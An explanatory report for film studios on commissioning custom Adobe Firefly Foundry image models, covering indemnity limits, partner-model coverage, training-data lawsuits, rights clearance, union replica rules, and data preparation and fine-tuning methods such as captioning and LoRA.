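The 2026 terms cover business customers on two Creative Cloud plans, Pro Plus and Edition 4. Adobe promises to defend them against claims that a Firefly output infringes copyright, trademark, privacy or publicity rights (which protect a person's name and likeness). It limits its liability to $10,000 per output or per claim, counting related claims as one. That might not cover the first month of legal fees. American courts can award up to $30,000 for each copyrighted work infringed, or $150,000 if the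 infringement was willful, even when the owner can't prove a loss.

Large companies can get better terms. Adobe's *Firefly Supplemental Coverage* (2024) adds patents to the list of rights and applies only when a customer's contract refers to it. Adobe's *General Terms* (2024) sets the limit at $3 million or twice the fees under the order, whichever is greater. The limit would be $3 million for a $1 million order and $10 million for a $5 million order.

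That limit appears to be a total for the whole agreement. Adobe's *Channel enablement deck* (2025), a set of sales slides for resellers, instead promises large customers up to $3 million "per asset". The difference would be enormous for a studio expecting to make thousands of images, and the studio should rely on the contract. The limit in the General Terms also applies to breaches of confidentiality, so claims over a leak of unreleased artwork and a copyright suit might both have to be covered by the same $3 million.

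The indemnity applies only to features on a list that Adobe maintains. Adobe's Firefly product description (2024) lists text-to-image generation, text effects, and tools for filling, extending and removing parts of a picture. It lists no video, audio or 3D features, and Adobe excludes anything still in beta. Unless the studio's contract adds to the list, the indemnity doesn't cover three of the five media that Adobe promises from Foundry, and it isn't clear whether it covers vector graphics.

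#### Why the standard terms suit advertising better than film

Adobe's exclusions cause little trouble for a marketing department that puts a picture exported from Photoshop on a website, but they're a much bigger problem for a film studio, whose artists usually change an output before using it.

Adobe won't pay for claims that arise from changing the output, even with Adobe's own software, or from combining it with other material. In a typical animated shot, an artist might generate the kitchen, repaint the window, add the fox and put in an actor's voice. Adobe would presumably still cover a claim about the soda can if nobody had altered the can. But if an artist had adjusted its colors, Adobe and the studio could argue at length about whether the adjustment caused the problem.

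The coverage period is also poorly suited to films. Under the enterprise terms, Adobe covers claims made during the license term. But people may watch a successful animated film for fifty years, and a rights holder could sue over a new release long after the studio has stopped paying Adobe.

Adobe can also tell a customer to stop using an output, and doesn't cover any use after that. A company can take a picture off its website in minutes, but a studio would have to replace a shot in a finished film, perhaps in dozens of languages and on every streaming service that carries it. The General Terms exclude lost profits and revenue between Adobe and the customer, so the studio would probably bear the cost of a delayed release.

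To stay covered, the customer must let Adobe run the defense and decide whether to settle. This could be uncomfortable if the company suing is a studio the customer works with on other films. Adobe can also respond to a claim by replacing or changing the technology or, if nothing else is practical, by ending access and refunding unused fees. A refund would do little to compensate a studio that lost its tuned model halfway through a production.

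#### Whether the studio's own material is covered

Adobe's *Firefly Custom Model* terms (2026) are the closest published guide to how the company might treat a tuned model. They include no separate indemnity for Custom Models. If the customer's Creative Cloud license includes an indemnity, Adobe treats the training pictures as part of the input to each generation.

Adobe excludes claims about outputs based on pictures, video or sound that would themselves infringe someone's rights. If a studio's fox character was copied from someone else's, Adobe won't pay when the model draws it. The exclusion shouldn't apply if the fox is original but the model adds another company's badger that it learned in base training.

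Many real cases will be harder to settle. A tuned model blends what it learned from Adobe's billion images with what it learned from the studio's archive, and nobody can simply look inside it to see where the badger's face came from. A faintly similar badger might appear in the background of one of the studio's old films. The contract should state who has to prove the source of the problem.

Foundry's terms aren't public. Adobe's Japanese-language list of product terms, which had entries as recent as 3 December 2026, lists Custom Models but not Foundry, so a studio can't assume that Foundry includes indemnity or follows the Custom Models terms. The studio can negotiate terms in its order, because the General Terms give a customer's individual order priority over all of Adobe's standard documents.

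### Which models the promise covers

Adobe calls other companies' models in its apps "partner models". In 2024, it announced plans to bring them into Photoshop, Premiere and Illustrator. Its strategy chief, Scott Belsky, expected most large customers to keep using commercially safe models for final work and to want partner models mainly for developing ideas, according to Axios' *Adobe struggles to stay creator-friendly in AI push* (2024).

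Ideas often end up in the final work. If an artist uses a partner model to design the badger and a colleague later gives that picture to Firefly as a reference, much of the finished badger's design comes from a model whose training data Adobe didn't choose.

The choice of models has since grown. After Adobe's MAX conference in November 2026, Creative Bloq's Ian Dean pointed out that Firefly now sat alongside models from ByteDance, Google, Kling, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. Dean argued that an artist choosing between them could assume that Adobe's promise of commercial safety covered them all. Adobe explains the distinction in its documentation, but Creative Bloq wanted a clearer warning when users generate content.

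The criticism is fair, and Adobe's naming makes the problem worse, because the Firefly app includes models that aren't Firefly models. When Creative Bloq asked about this earlier, Adobe's spokesperson limited the commercial-safety claim to the "Firefly family of creative models", a limit that an artist using the Firefly app could easily miss.

Since 8 May 2026, Adobe has protected customers with certain licenses when they use partner image and video models from Google and OpenAI (Adobe, 2026). The protection doesn't cover ByteDance, Kling or ElevenLabs. OpenAI's inclusion may be less useful to a film studio than it seems, because OpenAI has since closed Sora.

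This cover is also narrower than Firefly's. Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) covers copyright and patent claims but not publicity rights claims, and it excludes uses that violate a trademark. It also excludes claims from a customer's own data, including data used for fine-tuning, and outputs that the customer should have known were likely to infringe.

#### What "can be" built on Firefly means for Foundry

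In October 2025, Adobe said that Foundry models "can be" built on Firefly, which left room for Google's models as well. On the June 2026 product page, Adobe describes training "commercially safe Firefly models" on a brand's material. Both statements can be true if Firefly is the usual choice and Google's models are an option.

A studio that took the Google option would get a model trained on Google's data as well as its own, so Adobe's disclosures about Image Model 5 would be irrelevant. If Adobe applied its partner-model terms, the studio would also lose trademark cover and any protection for problems caused by its tuning material.

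A studio may have good reasons to choose Google anyway, such as better video. But Adobe's engineers shouldn't make that choice on the studio's behalf, or change it later when they update the model. The contract needs to name the base model and version for each medium.

### The authors' lawsuits over SlimLM

Several authors have sued Adobe, alleging that it trained language models, mainly SlimLM, on pirated books. SlimLM is a small model that helps people with documents on phones and other less powerful devices. The lawsuits don't include claims that Adobe trained Firefly on stolen pictures.

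Elizabeth Lyon, who writes guides to getting published, filed the first case in December 2025. It centers on a public dataset called SlimPajama, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025). SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), from a related suit by an Adobe shareholder, says that Adobe's own research identifies SlimPajama as SlimLM's training data. The dataset is a cleaned-up copy of an earlier one that included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books.

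Arthur Kleiner, who wrote *The Age of Heretics*, filed a similar case in February 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Kleiner v Adobe Inc* reports that the two authors combined their claims in April. Adobe had filed its answer by June, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World described as unsurprising.

The novelist E. Molly Tanzer sued separately in May. Tanzer also alleges that Adobe worked with NVIDIA to develop Nemotron, a family of language models, using books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. The evidence for this claim looks thinner than the evidence for the SlimLM claim, which starts from a dataset that Adobe reportedly named. Tanzer infers the piracy largely from the number of books involved and the lack of any public record of licenses for them.

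Tanzer's complaint uses Firefly as an example of good behavior. Tanzer argues that Adobe knows it should pay for training data, since it pays the people whose images it uses for Firefly. A plaintiff has no reason to be generous to Adobe, but the complaint seems to draw on Adobe's own statements and doesn't include an independent check of Firefly's data.

The shareholder, a union pension fund, accuses Adobe's executives of harming the company by approving an unlawful training strategy. Tech Jacks Solutions reports another shareholder suit, filed in June 2026, alleging that Adobe misled investors by marketing Firefly as "commercially safe". That case also relies on SlimPajama, according to the report. SlimPajama is weak evidence about the images used to train Firefly, because it is a text dataset and was used to train SlimLM.

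If the authors are right, Adobe was much less careful with SlimLM than it says it was with Firefly. "Made by Adobe" is therefore not proof of clean training data. This could matter even for an image service, since developers often use language models to caption training pictures or rewrite prompts. Adobe also plans to use unspecified open models from NVIDIA in Foundry. A studio can ask Adobe whether its project would use SlimLM or Nemotron at any stage.

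### Questions to put to Adobe before signing

A studio should get the answers in its own order, which takes priority over Adobe's standard terms.

1. Which base model and version will produce each medium, and will Adobe need the studio's consent to change it?
2. What did Adobe train its video, audio and 3D models on, and who supplied the unnamed private collections?
3. How much of the training data came from other companies' image generators, including through Adobe Stock?
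4. Which other models will Adobe use to caption the studio's material, rewrite prompts or check outputs?
5. Does the indemnity name Foundry, and does it cover all five media?
6. Does it still apply after artists retouch an output or combine it with other footage?
7. If an output infringes, who has to prove whether the problem came from the base model or from the studio's material?
8. Is the limit per output or for the whole agreement, and do legal fees count towards it?
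9. Will Adobe cover a claim that arrives after the contract ends, if the studio made the shot while it was a customer?
10. If Adobe tells the studio to stop using a shot in a released film, who pays to replace it?
11. Can the studio block partner models for everyone on a production, and can it check afterwards which model made a particular picture?

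## Clearing the rights in the studio's own material

A studio can own the copyright in a film and still need other people's permission to reuse parts of it, such as an actor's face, a song or a painting on a wall. The studio acquired enough rights in each of these to make, show and sell the film. Whether those rights also cover training a model depends on the contracts, most of which predate the idea.

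The chain of title is the set of documents that trace a right from its creator to its present owner. A studio usually has these documents for every film it has released, because distributors and insurers ask for them. They are a good place to start, but they show that the studio may release the film, and tuning a model on it requires a different permission. Elsakr told VentureBeat that Foundry customers can bring "whatever they have a license to contribute", and the studio has to work out what that is.

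### Sorting one archive

Suppose a studio owns a film about a harbor pilot, a character from a series of novels. In one shot, the pilot stands in a café in front of a mural while a song plays on the radio. The studio owns the shot, but the novelist may have rights in the character, the actor has rights in their own face and voice, and the muralist probably kept the copyright in the mural. The song may need two permissions, because the composition and the recording have separate copyrights.

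An item that appears only in the background can still lead to a legal claim. In 1997 an American appeals court let the artist Faith Ringgold pursue a claim over a poster of her work that appeared in a television sitcom for less than 27 seconds in total.

The studio could sort the *Gull Harbor* archive like this:

| Material | Document that settles it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Concept art by employees | Employment agreement | Include |
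| Freelance concept art | Signed work-for-hire agreement or transfer of copyright | Include if the document is broad enough; otherwise seek consent or leave out |
| Footage and dialogue of the lead actors | Each actor's contract, the union agreement behind it and any later consent | Seek consent |
| Shots with no recognizable people | The studio's own title to the film, plus location agreements | Include after checking the background |
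| The song on the radio | Licenses for the tune and for the recording | Leave out |
| The mural and a soda company's sign | The artist's release and the product-placement agreement | Mask |
| The harbor pilot as a character | The contract for the film rights to the novels | Seek the author's consent |

Rights in employees' art are easy to clear because American law treats whatever employees create as part of their job as the employer's work from the start ("work made for hire"). The studio should still check who the employer was, since many film artists work through their own company, known as a loan-out. In those cases, the studio needs a document transferring the rights from that company.

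A freelancer's painting counts as work made for hire only if it falls into one of the categories in the Copyright Act, which include contributions to a film, and both sides signed an agreement saying so. Otherwise, the artist owns the copyright until they transfer it in writing, and a paid invoice doesn't count as a transfer. American law also lets artists cancel most signed transfers after 35 years if they give at least two years' notice, so an artist who signed over a lighthouse design in 1991 could take back the American rights from 2026. The studio could keep using works it had already based on the design, but it's unclear whether a court would count a tuned model as one of them.

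Music licenses tend to be narrow, often covering a song only as it plays in a particular scene. If the studio kept the music, dialogue and sound effects on separate tracks, it can leave out the song and still train on the sound effects. If it has only the finished mix, it should probably leave the whole soundtrack out of the training data.

If an editor masks the mural with a gray box in every café shot, the model may learn that the café has a gray box on its wall. Painting plain plaster over the mural works better. If the lead is standing in front of the mural, it may be quicker to choose another shot.

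The studio's right to train on most of the archive could depend on its contract for the novels, so it should read that contract first. Every costume sketch of the pilot draws on the novelist's character. If the contract covers only "motion pictures," the right to train on all of that material is in doubt, even where salaried employees made it. If the novelist refuses permission, the studio can still train on the boats, the harbor and anything else its own artists invented, but the model will cover the setting rather than the franchise as a whole.

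### Training on an actor's footage is not the same as making a replica

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a performer's face, body or voice, used in place of something the performer would have done. Training on old footage and making a replica can each happen without the other. A studio could train a model on the 1991 film to teach it how fog looks over the harbor and never generate the lead actor, or it could scan the actor and build a replica without using the old films.

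The Hollywood union agreements regulate replicas in detail but contain very little about training. The main agreement for actors is between SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, and the alliance that bargains for the studios. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) set the basic rules. To use an actor's replica in a different film, a producer must negotiate payment and get the actor's written consent, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The producer generally can't get that consent when first hiring the actor, but can for a planned group of films, such as a trilogy, if the producer describes the use in each film and the actor also works on the others. If the actor has died, the producer must ask whoever represents their estate.

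Some older contracts allow the studio to use an actor's "simulated likeness and voice". According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, the union considers such lines void but has no arbitration ruling confirming this. A studio that finds one in its 2019 contracts shouldn't rely on it for a project.

#### What changed in 2026

SAG-AFTRA members approved a new four-year agreement with 91.4% of the vote, Screen Daily (2026) reported. It took effect on 1 July 2026. Studios can now make a convincing replica of an actor from a film's own footage, without a scan. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the new agreement confirms that such a replica has the same protection as one made from a scan. This is the change that matters most for Foundry, because studios can no longer argue that an actor who was never scanned has nothing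 to consent to.

Separate rules cover a replica that wasn't created as part of the actor's work on a particular film. Producers already needed consent to use one, but the price was negotiable. They must now pay at least the union's daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for later showings) wherever a live performance would have earned them. If a tuned model generates the 1991 lead for a new film in which the actor has no part, the studio needs consent under either set of rules, but it isn't obvious which set applies.

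The agreement also narrowed the exception that lets producers alter a recorded performance without consent if it stays substantially as "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now refers only to a script the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene, so a studio can't write new lines afterward and treat them as part of the script.

Producers must also limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need. Whether a tuned model counts as a replica is an open question, but if anyone with a login can type a character's name and get the actor's face, the studio should restrict access to the model as if it were one.

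The 2023 text makes exceptions to these rules for stunts too dangerous for a human and for scenes in which nobody could recognize the performer, such as one with a masked character. It also lets producers keep generating non-human characters without bargaining over them. A sea monster in the fourth *Gull Harbor* film would raise few of these problems unless an actor had voiced it.

#### What the agreement requires for training

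No matching consent rule covers training on old footage. In its FAQ, SAG-AFTRA tells members that a ban on training was "not something that we could achieve" in 2023, and that the union kept its right to argue that the law requires consent. The union also accepts that the employer legally owns everything created from an actor's work on a film, and describes the replica rules as exceptions it won by bargaining.

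In 2023 producers agreed to meet regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for footage used to train systems that create synthetic performers, invented people who don't resemble any particular actor. The promise also covered footage shot under earlier agreements, so the 1991 film would have been included. It didn't set a price or give actors a veto.

The 2026 agreement added a requirement that producers notify SAG-AFTRA when they license performances to an unaffiliated company for compensation and the company uses them to train an AI system that is commercially available to the public. Foundry, as Adobe describes it, doesn't meet these conditions, because the studio pays Adobe and the finished model is private. A studio could apparently train a Foundry model on thirty years of performances without notifying the union.

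I would be a mistake to read that as a reason not to ask.

A model trained on three films with the same lead actor will tend to reproduce the actor's face, and the studio needs the actor's consent to use most of the images it generates of that face. If the actor refuses after training, the studio can't release the model's most useful output. It makes more sense to ask before training, on separate forms, for permission to train on the actor's likeness and permission to use the generated images.

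Advertising offers a partial template for an actor's consent form for AI training. Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* describes a standard rider in which the producer states whether a replica will come from a new scan or from existing material, and identifies the material. A training form could similarly specify the films, the model, its permitted uses and what happens if the actor later withdraws.

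### Writers and directors

Engineers might use a screenplay to write captions for the footage, although an image model doesn't need one. Under the Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), a company must tell the guild if it is paid to license "literary material" to an unaffiliated company for training a public-facing commercial system. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, including any payment to writers.

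The guild's summary (WGA, 2026) describes the clause as covering both scripts and the produced projects based on them, but the contract text mentions only literary material. According to the summary, the contract prevails if the two differ. On either reading, the clause does not appear to cover a private Foundry model that the studio pays for. Writers can still raise the issue at the meetings on AI that the guild may request at least twice a year.

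Directors won a similar disclosure rule. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) reports that their new agreement also strengthens a director's creative authority over AI-generated footage.

### Animation artists

Animation artists have less protection than actors. The Animation Guild's *Contracts & Wages* lists a main agreement that runs from August 2024 to July 2027, so the guild didn't renegotiate it in 2026 with the others. Under that agreement, producers must tell artists if a project will use generative AI, and artists can ask to discuss alternatives. They can't refuse to use AI, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members*. They also can't stop a studio from training models on their work, as *3 Animation Guild leaders vote against new contract*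 (2024) reported.

Disney's animators work under a separate guild contract (The Animation Guild, 2026). It defines machine learning as drawing inferences from "patterns in submitted training data" and names diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. The definition fits a tuned image model well, but it doesn't by itself give artists any say over one.

Sony Pictures Animation kept even more freedom under the Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2025), which gives it an "unrestricted right to make technological changes". Artists who permanently lose their jobs to such a change can receive displacement pay, which is three weeks' pay after five to nine qualifying years. This compensates them for the lost job, whether or not their drawings trained the replacement.

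Voice actors have stronger protection. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) announced that a replica no longer has to sound like an actor's natural voice to be protected. The rule suits animation, where actors may voice characters in ways that sound nothing like their natural voices. Even if an animation archive contains no human faces, its soundtracks contain actors' performances.

### Laws on faces and voices

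Union agreements don't cover everybody in an archive, and American protection for likenesses comes mainly from the states.

- **California** has, since January 2025, refused to enforce certain contract terms that let a replica replace a person's work. The law applies if the term doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating it. A companion law generally requires an estate's consent for a realistic replica of a dead performer in a film, with damages of at least $10,000.
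- **New York** has a similar law on replica contracts and separate protection for dead performers.
- **Tennessee's** ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices as well as names and faces. It can also reach people who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. A model of a whole harbor town probably wouldn't qualify, but a model tuned on one star might.
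- **Illinois** restricts unauthorized digital replicas and has a much older law on biometric data. The older law could matter if engineers use face recognition to label the archive, because it requires consent before a company collects measurements of a person's face.

These laws mostly concern what a studio generates or collects, and none sets out a general right to refuse training. Other rules apply to foreign casts. In the European Union, a recognizable face or voice is personal data, so the studio needs a lawful basis for processing it even if it owns the film.

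### Whether owning the work is enough

The studios base their case on ownership. They paid the artists, took the financial risk and own the copyright, and the law doesn't normally require an owner to ask an employee before using the work in a new way. Animators have always learned a character by copying their predecessors' drawings, and studios didn't pay the predecessors for this.

Artists and performers answer that they agreed to their pay before this use existed. They also argue that it differs from earlier uses because a model trained on a designer's work may do some of the work that the designer would otherwise have been hired to do. Releasing an old film on videocassette didn't let a studio make its next film with fewer artists.

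The argument that old contracts don't cover AI training is much stronger for people who licensed work to a studio than for its employees. Courts have struggled with this kind of argument whenever a new technology arrived. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), an appeals court held that a license to show a film containing a song on television didn't cover videocassettes. Ten years later, in a dispute over Stravinsky's music in Disney's *Fantasia*, another appeals court read a 1939 license broadly enough to include home video. Both decisions depended on how much the owner had licensed. A novelist, songwriter or muralist can make the same argument about training because they granted the studio only certain rights. An employee whose drawings belonged to the studio from the start has no grant to dispute, so salaried artists depend on bargaining or the studio's goodwill.

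The artists' public statements reflect that weakness. Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* and sat on the Animation Guild's negotiating committee, objected in 2024 that "studios can force you to use AI." Joey Clift, who worked with the committee, said members were scared of losing careers they had spent decades building. The guild's board replied that producers would never have accepted a ban, and that a ban would have pushed work to non-union studios. Members approved the contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024).

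Written By, the Writers Guild's magazine, described generative models as built on "the mass theft of writers' work". When Disney licensed its characters to OpenAI in December 2025, the guild said the deal appeared to sanction that theft. Foundry's licensed base model avoids part of this complaint, but not the part about pay. In its account of its Foundry project, Disney calls itself "creator-driven" but doesn't mention consulting or paying the artists whose work trained the model.

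Payment is hard to design even for a willing studio, because nobody can measure how much one sketch contributed to a generated picture. A flat share is simple, but the payments would be small. If a studio split 5% of a $1 million project among 500 contributors, each would get $100. Payments tied to use could be worth more, and SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek something like this in 2026, with producers paying into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called the idea a nonstarter because such use was still hypothetical. The two sides settled on a duty to bargain and a rule that a synthetic performer in a human role must bring "significant additional value", which the agreement doesn't define.

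### Why talent agencies care

The three big agencies among Foundry's partners represent many of the people whose permission a studio would need. Their clients control the use of their own faces and voices, and some are novelists or screenwriters who kept rights in the underlying stories. For *Gull Harbor*, the same agency might represent both the lead actor and the novelist, and could block the most valuable part of the project on behalf of either.

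Agencies also earn commission when clients are paid, so they have reason to prefer a system that requires permission over one that doesn't. Lourd of CAA praised Adobe for recognizing the importance of "protecting creators' rights and intellectual property". His support may make clients more willing to consider an agreement, but a studio still needs each client's signature.

### What Adobe checks

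Adobe lists "IP collection and validation" as part of the Foundry process. Elsakr's post for Adobe says only that this helps make sure the material is "appropriate from the outset". It doesn't say whether Adobe's staff read contracts, check the pictures for logos and faces, or just ask the customer to confirm that it has the rights.

An engineer checking the material by eye can spot a soda company's sign in a café, but can't tell from a painting whether the artist was an employee, or from a film clip whether the novelist's contract covers AI. Adobe's statement that customers "retain full ownership" of their training data doesn't give a studio rights it never had. Adobe's indemnity may not cover infringing material that the studio supplies, so the studio should assume that it is responsible for clearance and ask Adobe for a written list of what the validation step covers.

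### Why design archives are easier

Disney's first Foundry project avoided many of these problems. The company says it customized the model with more than 70 years of work by Walt Disney Imagineering, from concept art to technical designs. A ride designer's sketch usually includes no actors, songs or incidental brands. If the designer was on staff, one employment record may be enough to clear thousands of drawings, compared with the dozen documents that a single crowded film shot may need.

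Animation has a similar advantage because artists make everything in the frame, so a mural or other outside artwork won't be filmed by accident. A studio with the fox from the earlier examples would mainly need to check its rights to freelancers' work, voice actors' performances, music and any book the story is based on. It should also look for characters modeled on a real actor's face.

Even a design archive can hold other companies' property. Disney's Tower of Terror ride, for instance, uses *The Twilight Zone* under license from CBS. Drawings of the ride's elevator machinery may be safe to train on while drawings of the show's title sequence are not, even if the same employee made both.

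### Why mistakes are expensive after training

A painting can be removed before training by deleting its file, but after training there is no separate part of the model to delete, because thousands of other pictures changed the same parameters. Adobe can block certain prompts or filter the results, but the model will still have learned from the painting. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that try to reverse the effect of particular examples, though it's difficult to prove that nothing remains.

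The reliable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before the painting was added and retrain without it. The studio then has to repeat its testing and may have to check pictures it has already made. Regulators have sometimes required steps this drastic. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

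Suppose, with invented figures, that retraining and retesting would cost $200,000, and that a lawyer can resolve each of 300 doubtful paintings for $200. Reviewing them all would cost $60,000, so on these costs alone the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of having to retrain by more than 30 percentage points. Leaving out all 300 costs almost nothing, and will hardly affect the model if the studio has 5,000 cleared paintings of the same harbor. The lawyer's time is better spent on irreplaceable material, such as the only surviving designs for the pilot's boat.

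The studio can limit the damage from a rights dispute by asking Adobe to train the model in stages. Adobe would first train on employees' art and shots of empty locations, save that version, and only then add footage that depends on an actor's consent. If the actor's estate later wins a dispute, Adobe can return to the saved version instead of starting again from the base Firefly model. This works only if the studio has recorded which files went into each stage and which document cleared each file.

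## Preparing the material and retraining the model

Once a studio has cleared its material, Adobe's engineers can start work on the model. Elsakr told VentureBeat that Adobe's team helps the customer choose the data, moves it securely to Adobe, tags it, and then resumes training the base model with it. The first results can take a couple of months, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Adobe just built an industrial-grade AI weapon for the world’s biggest brands*.

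Adobe hasn't published a technical paper on Foundry, but its job advertisements add a few details. *Manager, Applied Science for Data* (2026) describes a role in charge of curating, annotating and versioning training data for "Custom Foundation Models". Other developers have disclosed more about how they prepare data for image and video models, and Adobe probably follows similar practices.

### Choosing the pictures

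Some pictures in a studio's archive, such as rejected designs, would make the model worse. Suppose the designers worked on the fox with the notched ear for eight months before anyone thought of the notch. The archive could then hold more paintings of the fox with two whole ears than with the notch, and the model would train on both without any indication of which version the director approved. Engineers can leave the early paintings out, or label them as early designs if the landscapes behind the fox are useful for training.

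Production files also contain marks not meant for the audience. Dailies often have a running timecode in the corner, and character sheets have arrows and handwritten notes. If enough of the training pictures have these marks, the model will add similar ones, such as garbled timecode, to the pictures it generates. Cropping the training pictures usually solves the problem.

Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames, but when a character stands still for five seconds, 120 of them are almost the same picture. If each frame is used 10 times in training, the model is trained on nearly the same picture 1,200 times. This repetition makes the model more likely to copy the picture. When Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2023, most had appeared at least 100 times in its training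 data, although the researchers had deliberately searched among duplicates.

To find near-duplicates, a program reduces each picture to a list of numbers and compares the lists. The engineer decides how similar two pictures must be before the program discards one. If that threshold is low, the program may discard a drawing of an angry Tansy because it differs from a worried one only in the eyebrows. Someone who knows the character should check a sample of the discarded pictures.

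The engineers also have to balance how often each character appears in training. Tansy the fox may be in most of the archive's pictures and the miller in only a few hundred, so a model trained on every picture equally often will learn Tansy well and the miller badly. Showing the miller's pictures more often helps, but too much repetition teaches the model to copy them.

### Sending the files

Another Adobe job advertisement, *Senior Manager, Applied Science*, describes the separation of customers' material as "strict data isolation". Adobe doesn't explain whether the phrase means separate computers, separate storage or only separate access permissions. It also hasn't said how long it keeps customers' files after training.

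The studio should send Adobe a list of every file's name, version, rights document and checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. Adobe can use the checksums to confirm that everything arrived intact. The studio can use the list later to find out which version of a drawing went into which model.

Converting frames for training can also introduce color errors. Effects houses often store film frames in formats that hold a much wider range of brightness and color than an ordinary screen can show, and someone has to convert them before an ordinary image model can learn from them. If two departments convert them differently, Tansy's green scarf will be slightly yellow in half the training pictures and slightly blue in the other half, and the model will treat both as correct.

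### Writing captions

Captions teach the model which words go with which parts of a picture. Suppose the archive has 1,000 paintings of Tansy the fox, 900 of them with the village mill wheel in the background, and every caption is just "Tansy". Because no other word in the captions accounts for the wheel, the model learns that "Tansy" means a fox with a mill wheel behind it. When an artist asks for Tansy on the moon, the picture may well include a mill wheel.

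A more useful caption would be "Tansy in a green scarf, standing in front of the water mill, dusk, wide shot". It names the character, costume, place and type of shot, so the model can connect the wheel with "water mill" and the framing with "wide shot". An artist can then change one of these elements without changing the others.

Good captions alone can't teach the model to tell Tansy from the mill. If the two always appear together, so do their names, and the model can't learn which name refers to which. The 100 paintings set elsewhere are therefore especially valuable. An animation studio will usually also have pictures of the mill with nobody in front of it, because artists paint backgrounds separately from characters.

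Captions should mention whatever can change and usually leave out what can't. If the character Tansy always has a notched ear, her name alone can stand for it. If every caption says "Tansy with a notched ear", an artist may have to type the same phrase to get the notch. The tags for Adobe's Custom Models, however, describe the character as a whole, so they should include permanent features.

Writing 200,000 captions by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. Most developers now have another AI model write them. OpenAI trained its DALL-E 3 image generator on a set of captions that was 95% machine-written and reported in 2023 that detailed captions helped the model follow prompts.

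A general captioning model would label Tansy "a cartoon fox" and the mill "a wooden building", so the studio needs to supply the names. Animation studios often have a production database that records which characters, costumes and sets are in each shot, and a program can combine those records with the model's description. For live action, shot lists and the script supervisor's notes can provide similar information. The names have to be consistent, so if three departments call the same place "the mill", "Old Mill" and "the miller's house", the engineers should settle on one before training.

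### Keeping some pictures back

Before training, the engineers should set aside some material, called a held-out set, that the model never learns from. They test the model on it during training. If the model keeps improving on its training pictures but gets worse on the held-out ones, it has started to memorize.

The people preparing the material need to divide the archive into training and held-out sets by scene or shot. If they divide it frame by frame, frame 100 of a shot could land in the training set and frame 101, which is almost the same picture, in the held-out set. The model would then do well on the held-out set because it had memorized nearly identical frames, and nobody would notice the problem.

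The studio can also hold back a combination, for example by training the model on pictures of the badger and of the rowing boat but not on any picture of the badger in the boat. The model can't copy that scene from its training data, so its output shows whether it can combine familiar things in a new way.

### What the computer tries to minimize

In each training step, a computer adds noise to a picture and the model estimates that noise. For a diffusion model, a standard way to write the goal is:

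**L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c; θ)‖² ]**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce |
| θ | The model's parameters |
| ε | The random noise that the computer added |
| xₜ | The training picture with the noise mixed in |
| t | The amount of noise, from almost none to nothing but noise |
| c | The caption, converted into numbers |
| f | The model, whose output is its estimate of the noise |
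| ‖ ‖² | The squared differences between the real and estimated noise, added up over the whole picture |
| E | The average over many pictures, captions, noise patterns and noise levels |

If the noise at one point is 0.8 and the model estimates 0.5, that point adds 0.3 squared, or 0.09, to the loss. Flow models, a closely related type, learn to estimate the direction from picture to noise instead of the noise itself.

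The formula gives every part of the picture equal weight, which is a problem for a character designer. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide and high, a notch measuring 20 by 20 pixels takes up 0.04% of the area, so the model can get it wrong and still have a very low loss. Many image models also shrink pictures to an eighth of their width and height before training, which leaves the notch less than three units across. Close-ups help a great deal, because a notch that measures 200 by 200 pixels counts for 100 times as much.

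Engineers can use the same formula to train a base model, fine-tune it on twenty drawings or resume its original training. These three methods differ in their starting parameters, the pictures they use and how many parameters they allow to change.

### Changing every parameter or adding a few

Most of a model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full tuning can change every number in them. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices.

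Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, leaves the original matrix alone and trains a small addition to it:

**W′ = W + BA**

W is the original matrix and W′ is the adapted one. B has 4,096 rows and, typically, 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full-sized matrix that the computer can add to W. The 16 is the rank, which limits how many independent kinds of change the addition can make. B and A have 65,536 numbers each, so the computer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.78% as many.

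LoRA saves a lot of memory because the computer has to keep several extra values for every parameter it trains. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per trained parameter, so full tuning of a model with 12 billion parameters takes about 192 gigabytes. LoRA needs about 26 gigabytes if it trains 0.78% as many parameters and stores the unchanged ones at 2 bytes each. Both methods need more memory to process the pictures.

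Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA for language models in 2021. The following year, Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google and Boston University showed with DreamBooth that an image model could learn a particular dog or backpack from three to five photographs. DreamBooth originally changed all of the model's weights, but hobbyists soon combined the two methods, and small LoRA files for particular characters spread widely online.

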